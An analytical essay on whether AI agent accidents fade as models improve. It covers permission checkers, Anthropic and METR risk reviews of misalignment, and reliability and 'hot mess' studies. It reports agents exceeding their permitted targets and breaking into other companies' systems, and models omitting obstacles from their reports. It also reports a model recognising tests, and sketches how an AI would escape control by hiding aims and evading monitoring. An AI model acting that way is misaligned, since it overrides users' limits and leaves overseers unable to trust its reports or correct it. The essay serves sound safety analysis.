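By default, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of these requests. Careful reviewers would accept that many if 93% of the proposed actions were fine, but Anthropic also describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve and so become less likely to catch a dangerous request. Attention is not always enough either, since Grigorev read his agent's plan to run the destroy command and found it logical.

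Anthropic's alternative is to have a second AI model check risky actions before they run. The checker sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. Anthropic tested it on 52 real overeager actions from its employees' sessions and on 10,000 ordinary tool calls. The checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary calls but let through 17% of the overeager actions.

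In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly counted something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

Fifty-two actions is a small sample, but if the result holds, the checker would stop about five in six of the overeager actions that would otherwise go ahead. That is a big improvement for the many people who have turned approvals off. Anthropic concedes that the checker is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully, and does not recommend it as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. These accidents are preventable in the sense that known measures can make them much rarer, though some will still happen.

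### Losing data and losing control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they can't stop or correct it. An accident leaves them able to do both. The Replit agent did nothing to stop Lemkin from restoring his database, and nobody at PocketOS had to take back control of the company's servers from an agent.

Incompetence makes loss of control less likely. To escape human control for long, a system would probably have to hide its aims during testing, get past monitoring, obtain computing power and keep running while people tried to shut it down. An agent that can't reliably tell a test system from a live one would probably make a mistake, and a single mistake could expose it.

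Some experts support this argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which roughly means the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the report's argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

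This is probably the best evidence for people who find AI failures reassuring, because the reviewers gave more weight to what the models could not do than to Anthropic's efforts to make them safe. But Jurkovic and colleagues were guarded in their agreement. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They called their own review relatively lightweight, since it relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also veto publication, although METR said it changed no conclusions during the company's review.

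The reassurance covers only catastrophic harm from misalignment. Deleted databases and lost homework are fully compatible with a low rating.

It may also soon become outdated. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the document, notes that Anthropic's rating for misalignment had risen from "very low" to "low" since its February report. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that the relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the separate danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning.

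Nobody has a dependable way to tell when limited capability stops offering protection. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for a period of months. Better safeguards could replace this protection as the models' weaknesses disappear, but METR's reviewers were not relying on them yet.

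The four security tests that reached real systems also show that an accident can be hard to distinguish from a loss of control. The misconfigured connection was an ordinary human error. But a weaker model with the same connection and instructions would probably have failed to break into anything, so in that setting the models' skill helped make the accident possible.

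## Whether accidents fade as agents become more capable

The two sides disagree most about what happens as agents improve. If accidents come from incompetence, the problem should shrink by itself as agents become more competent. People who worry about accidents reply that agents can become more capable without becoming much more dependable. Some also expect skilled agents to have rarer but worse accidents.

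### How far the premise of incompetence has aged

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance projects that somebody paid for, and measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at a high effort setting, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21% in the same table, so the best score roughly doubled with one release.

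The 2.5% success rate is out of date, but the best agent still fails on more than half of these projects. Its 41% success rate is high enough to tempt people into handing over real work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes how the new model helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. When a live system is moved from one setup to another, a wrong command can destroy data.

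The index doesn't measure accidents. A failed project usually means a poor video or a broken spreadsheet, and an agent could produce excellent work while damaging something else in the process.

### Whether reliability has kept up

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues measured reliability separately from capability. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

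Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, and changed details such as date formats. They scored four dimensions of reliability from 0 to 1:

- **Consistency** is how similar the results, the steps and the costs are when an agent repeats a task. For results, the score on each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. Five successes out of five score 1, and so do five failures, but three successes out of five score only 0.04.
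- **Robustness** is accuracy under the altered conditions divided by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1.
- **Predictability** compares the agent's stated confidence after each task with whether it succeeded. The score is 1 minus the average squared gap between the two.
- **Safety** is 1 − P(violation) × expected severity, where a violation is a broken rule, such as changing a booking without permission, and the expected severity is the average among tasks with a violation.

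Overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months of new models, while accuracy climbed steadily. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost nonexistent on GAIA. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less, perhaps because they can solve a problem in more ways. Most agents coped well with failing tools, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the request.

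This is weaker support for the view that accidents will persist than it appears, because the overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability but leaves out safety, the dimension closest to accidents. The researchers excluded safety deliberately because an average can hide a rare catastrophe among many good results. On safety alone, the newest models broke rules markedly less often, and the most capable model from each company complied best. Most of the remaining violations were low or moderate in severity, and the most common kind was a wrong charge or refund.

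The study supports the view that accidents will fade, but its safety score is a rough guide to the worst ones. The score weights minor violations at 0.25 and the worst at 1, so four minor violations in 100 tasks count the same as one disaster (0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01 × 1). Real losses vary by far more than a factor of four. The tests are also small, with 26 tasks and five attempts at each, or 130 runs in total. A failure that happens once in 1,000 runs would have only about a 12% chance of appearing in them (1 − 0.999^130). An older AI model, GPT-4o, judged the violations, which adds some error.

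Newer models are more predictable in that they are better calibrated. When they report 80% confidence, they succeed closer to 80% of the time. But they are not consistently better at discrimination, the ability to tell their successes from their failures. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it has stagnated, and some of the newest models do worse. A user may therefore know that an agent gets a fifth of its work wrong without knowing which fifth to check. Poor discrimination also makes it hard for an agent to judge when to stop and ask for help.

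Rabanser and colleagues accept that perfect capability would remove the need to consider reliability separately, since a model that always succeeds is also consistent and can safely be certain of everything. But current models are far from that point on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder tasks as models improve. Below perfect accuracy, two models with the same success rate can differ in how predictably they fail. Users can keep a model away from tasks it always fails, but they can't do this if it fails on different tasks each time. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant for someone who checks its work, but unfit to run unattended.

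This answer shows that capability and reliability are different, but not that accidents will persist, because the two can still improve together, as capability and rule-following did here. Even perfect accuracy might not be enough to prevent accidents, though, because an agent can finish a task correctly and still take an overeager action along the way.

The researchers also argue that tests like theirs could have revealed the weakness behind the Replit deletion before release, for instance by checking whether the agent still obeyed an instruction to leave the database alone when it was reworded. That is plausible, but they didn't test Replit's agent, and the shared live database would have remained dangerous however well the agent scored.

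### Fewer improper actions, more omissions

The newest models in that study were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Newer models have since overtaken all three, and the best evidence about these newer models comes from the companies that make them.

OpenAI reported that in one of its evaluations, GPT-6 Astra caused unintended outcomes, such as deleting data or sharing a dashboard too widely, 89% less often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes another test, which the company designed after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards it has in normal use, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

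If these large improvements carry over to real work, they are the strongest evidence that this kind of accident fades. An 89% fall leaves about a ninth of the original rate, so use would have to grow roughly ninefold to cancel it out. A score of zero calls for more caution, because OpenAI built the test around a failure it already knew about, and the next serious accident may look quite different.

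The results for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released in November 2026, were more mixed. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, they took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two other tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI has added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions.

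An omission destroys nothing by itself, but a user who doesn't know that a file was missing may rely on a report that lacks its contents, or delete the original because they think the agent has already processed it. The same models can therefore cause one kind of damage less often but leave another kind undiscovered more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also records more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra could tell when it was being tested, which makes its good behaviour in tests somewhat weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use.

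### Whether the remaining errors become more erratic

As errors become rarer, the ones that remain may change in kind. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They put the same question to a model many times, usually at least 30, and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

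Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. On a multiple-choice question, a model that always picks the same wrong option has bias but no variance, while one that keeps changing its answer has a lot of variance. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 when the model repeats the same mistake every time and 1 when all of the error comes from inconsistency.

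The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. They also trained small models to imitate a mathematical procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface.

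Error-incoherence rose on every type of task as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Models often reason longer because a question is hard, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but less consistent.

Model size had a less regular effect. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed level or rose, and the rise was noisy. In the bowl experiment, larger models reduced bias much faster than variance, which suggests they learned the right target before they learned to reach it reliably.

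Averaging several answers to a question reduced the variance, as statistical theory predicts. This helps little with irreversible actions, such as deleting a database, because an agent can't repeat them and average the results.

From these findings, Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehaviour, and will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. In a shorter account of the work, they imagine an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, so the plant melts down. They add that a model could still pursue a misaligned goal very consistently if developers trained that goal into it by mistake, for example by rewarding the wrong behaviour.

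Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the amount of error from variance falls. Higher error-incoherence in better models therefore doesn't show that they will have more accidents. Suppose a model has a total error of 0.20, of which 0.10 is variance, and its successor has a total error of 0.10, of which 0.07 is variance. Error-incoherence has risen from 50% to 70%, but the error from variance has fallen by 30%. The share rose because consistent error fell faster, from 0.10 to 0.03.

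Critics made this point soon after the paper appeared, and added that the word "incoherence" is easy to misread. A broken program that gives the same answer to every question has an error-incoherence of zero, even though it is not coherent in the ordinary sense. A highly capable system that makes very few errors could have a high incoherence score if most of its remaining error came from inconsistency. Critics also accused the researchers of emphasising the experiments in which larger models were more erratic, when in most size comparisons the larger models were as consistent as the smaller ones or more so.

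The more important objection is that the measurement could miss misalignment. The small models in these experiments often repeated a wrong answer because they didn't know the right one, and that kind of bias has little to do with having a bad goal. A capable system with a hidden goal might do well on the tests and pursue the goal only elsewhere. Its few test errors could then be ordinary slips, so the measurement would make it look erratic but harmless.

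The result on length is also disputed. A long chain of reasoning may be able to make more of the possible answers look right than a short one can. If so, the pattern could come partly from the questions, and comparing attempts at the same question would not rule that out.

The researchers conceded that their wording had caused confusion and that they had sometimes overstated what the results implied for alignment. They revised the shorter account to call the results "a piece of evidence" and to describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. But they defended the main idea, arguing that the kind of error that remains is worth measuring because AI companies work hard to reduce total error while nobody is trying to control which kind is left. They also argued that a model whose wrong aims change between attempts would be less dangerous than one that has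 the same wrong aim every time. They hold that measured trends are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments.

The finding about length is the study's most useful one for predicting accidents, because people are giving agents longer and longer jobs. The study is much weaker evidence about superintelligent systems, which would be very different from the mid-2025 models it tested on tasks such as multiple-choice questions.

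Even with present agents, an accident is not necessarily the result of an inconsistent error. Nobody has rerun the PocketOS task 30 times to see how often the agent would delete the volume, so it is unknown whether that error was consistent. Some accidents may come from mistakes an agent would make every time. When Grigorev's old state file described the real course platform as something to remove, a careful agent might have made the same error on every attempt, and so might a person. Better testing can catch consistent mistakes before release if somebody thinks to set up the right situation. Erratic errors are harder to catch because an agent can pass a test once and later fail the same task.

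### Whether skill makes accidents worse

Greater skill could also increase the damage an agent does when it goes wrong. In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta entered other companies' systems without being told to. Incompetence protects against this kind of harm, and METR's reviewers judged catastrophic risk to be low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

Lorin Hochstein, who writes about how complex software fails, expects skill to cause trouble in a more ordinary setting. In Surfing Complexity's *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, he discusses Boris Tane's proposal to let agents respond to outages first. Tane has founded a company based on the idea. Engineers now take turns being on call, and an alarm may wake one of them at night. Under Tane's plan, an agent would investigate the alarm, fix what it could and call a person only when it met something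 new.

Hochstein thinks that some companies will do this and that the agent, which needs permission to change live systems, will fix many problems without waking anyone. Eventually, though, an outage will be too complicated for it. Tane expects the agent to call for help when that happens. Hochstein fears that it will attempt a repair, make the outage worse and keep trying. The engineers would then arrive late and have to deal with the effects of several failed repairs as well as the original problem. The agent might even keep changing the system while they tried to restore it.

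Hochstein starts from Ashby's Law, a principle in the theory of control systems that says a controller must be complex to handle a wide range of situations. Agents are complex enough to deal with outages that a simple script could not, but the same complexity makes their behaviour hard for people to predict. Hochstein expects this to get worse with more advanced models, because their behaviour will become more complicated but not necessarily more human. Engineers can usually guess what a colleague would have tried, but they have much less practice doing this with agents.

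This is a prediction, and Hochstein doesn't claim that such an outage has happened yet. Even if he is right, a company could be better off on average. Suppose engineers deal with 100 one-hour outages a year. An agent fixes 98 of them in five minutes each but makes the other two last a day each. Total downtime falls from 100 hours to about 56, while the longest outage grows from one hour to 24. A hospital probably shouldn't accept that trade, though a news website might.

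Much depends on whether agents can recognise the outages they are likely to get wrong. Rabanser and colleagues measured this kind of discrimination and found that it had generally improved on the structured airline tasks but not on the open-ended ones. A complicated outage is more like an open-ended task. The GPT-6.2 models also tend to leave out obstacles, which is a further reason for doubt because an engineer taking over needs to know exactly what the agent tried and what stopped it. A company can avoid relying on the agent's judgement by setting a fixed limit, such as two failed repairs, after which the software withdraws the agent's permissions and calls a person.
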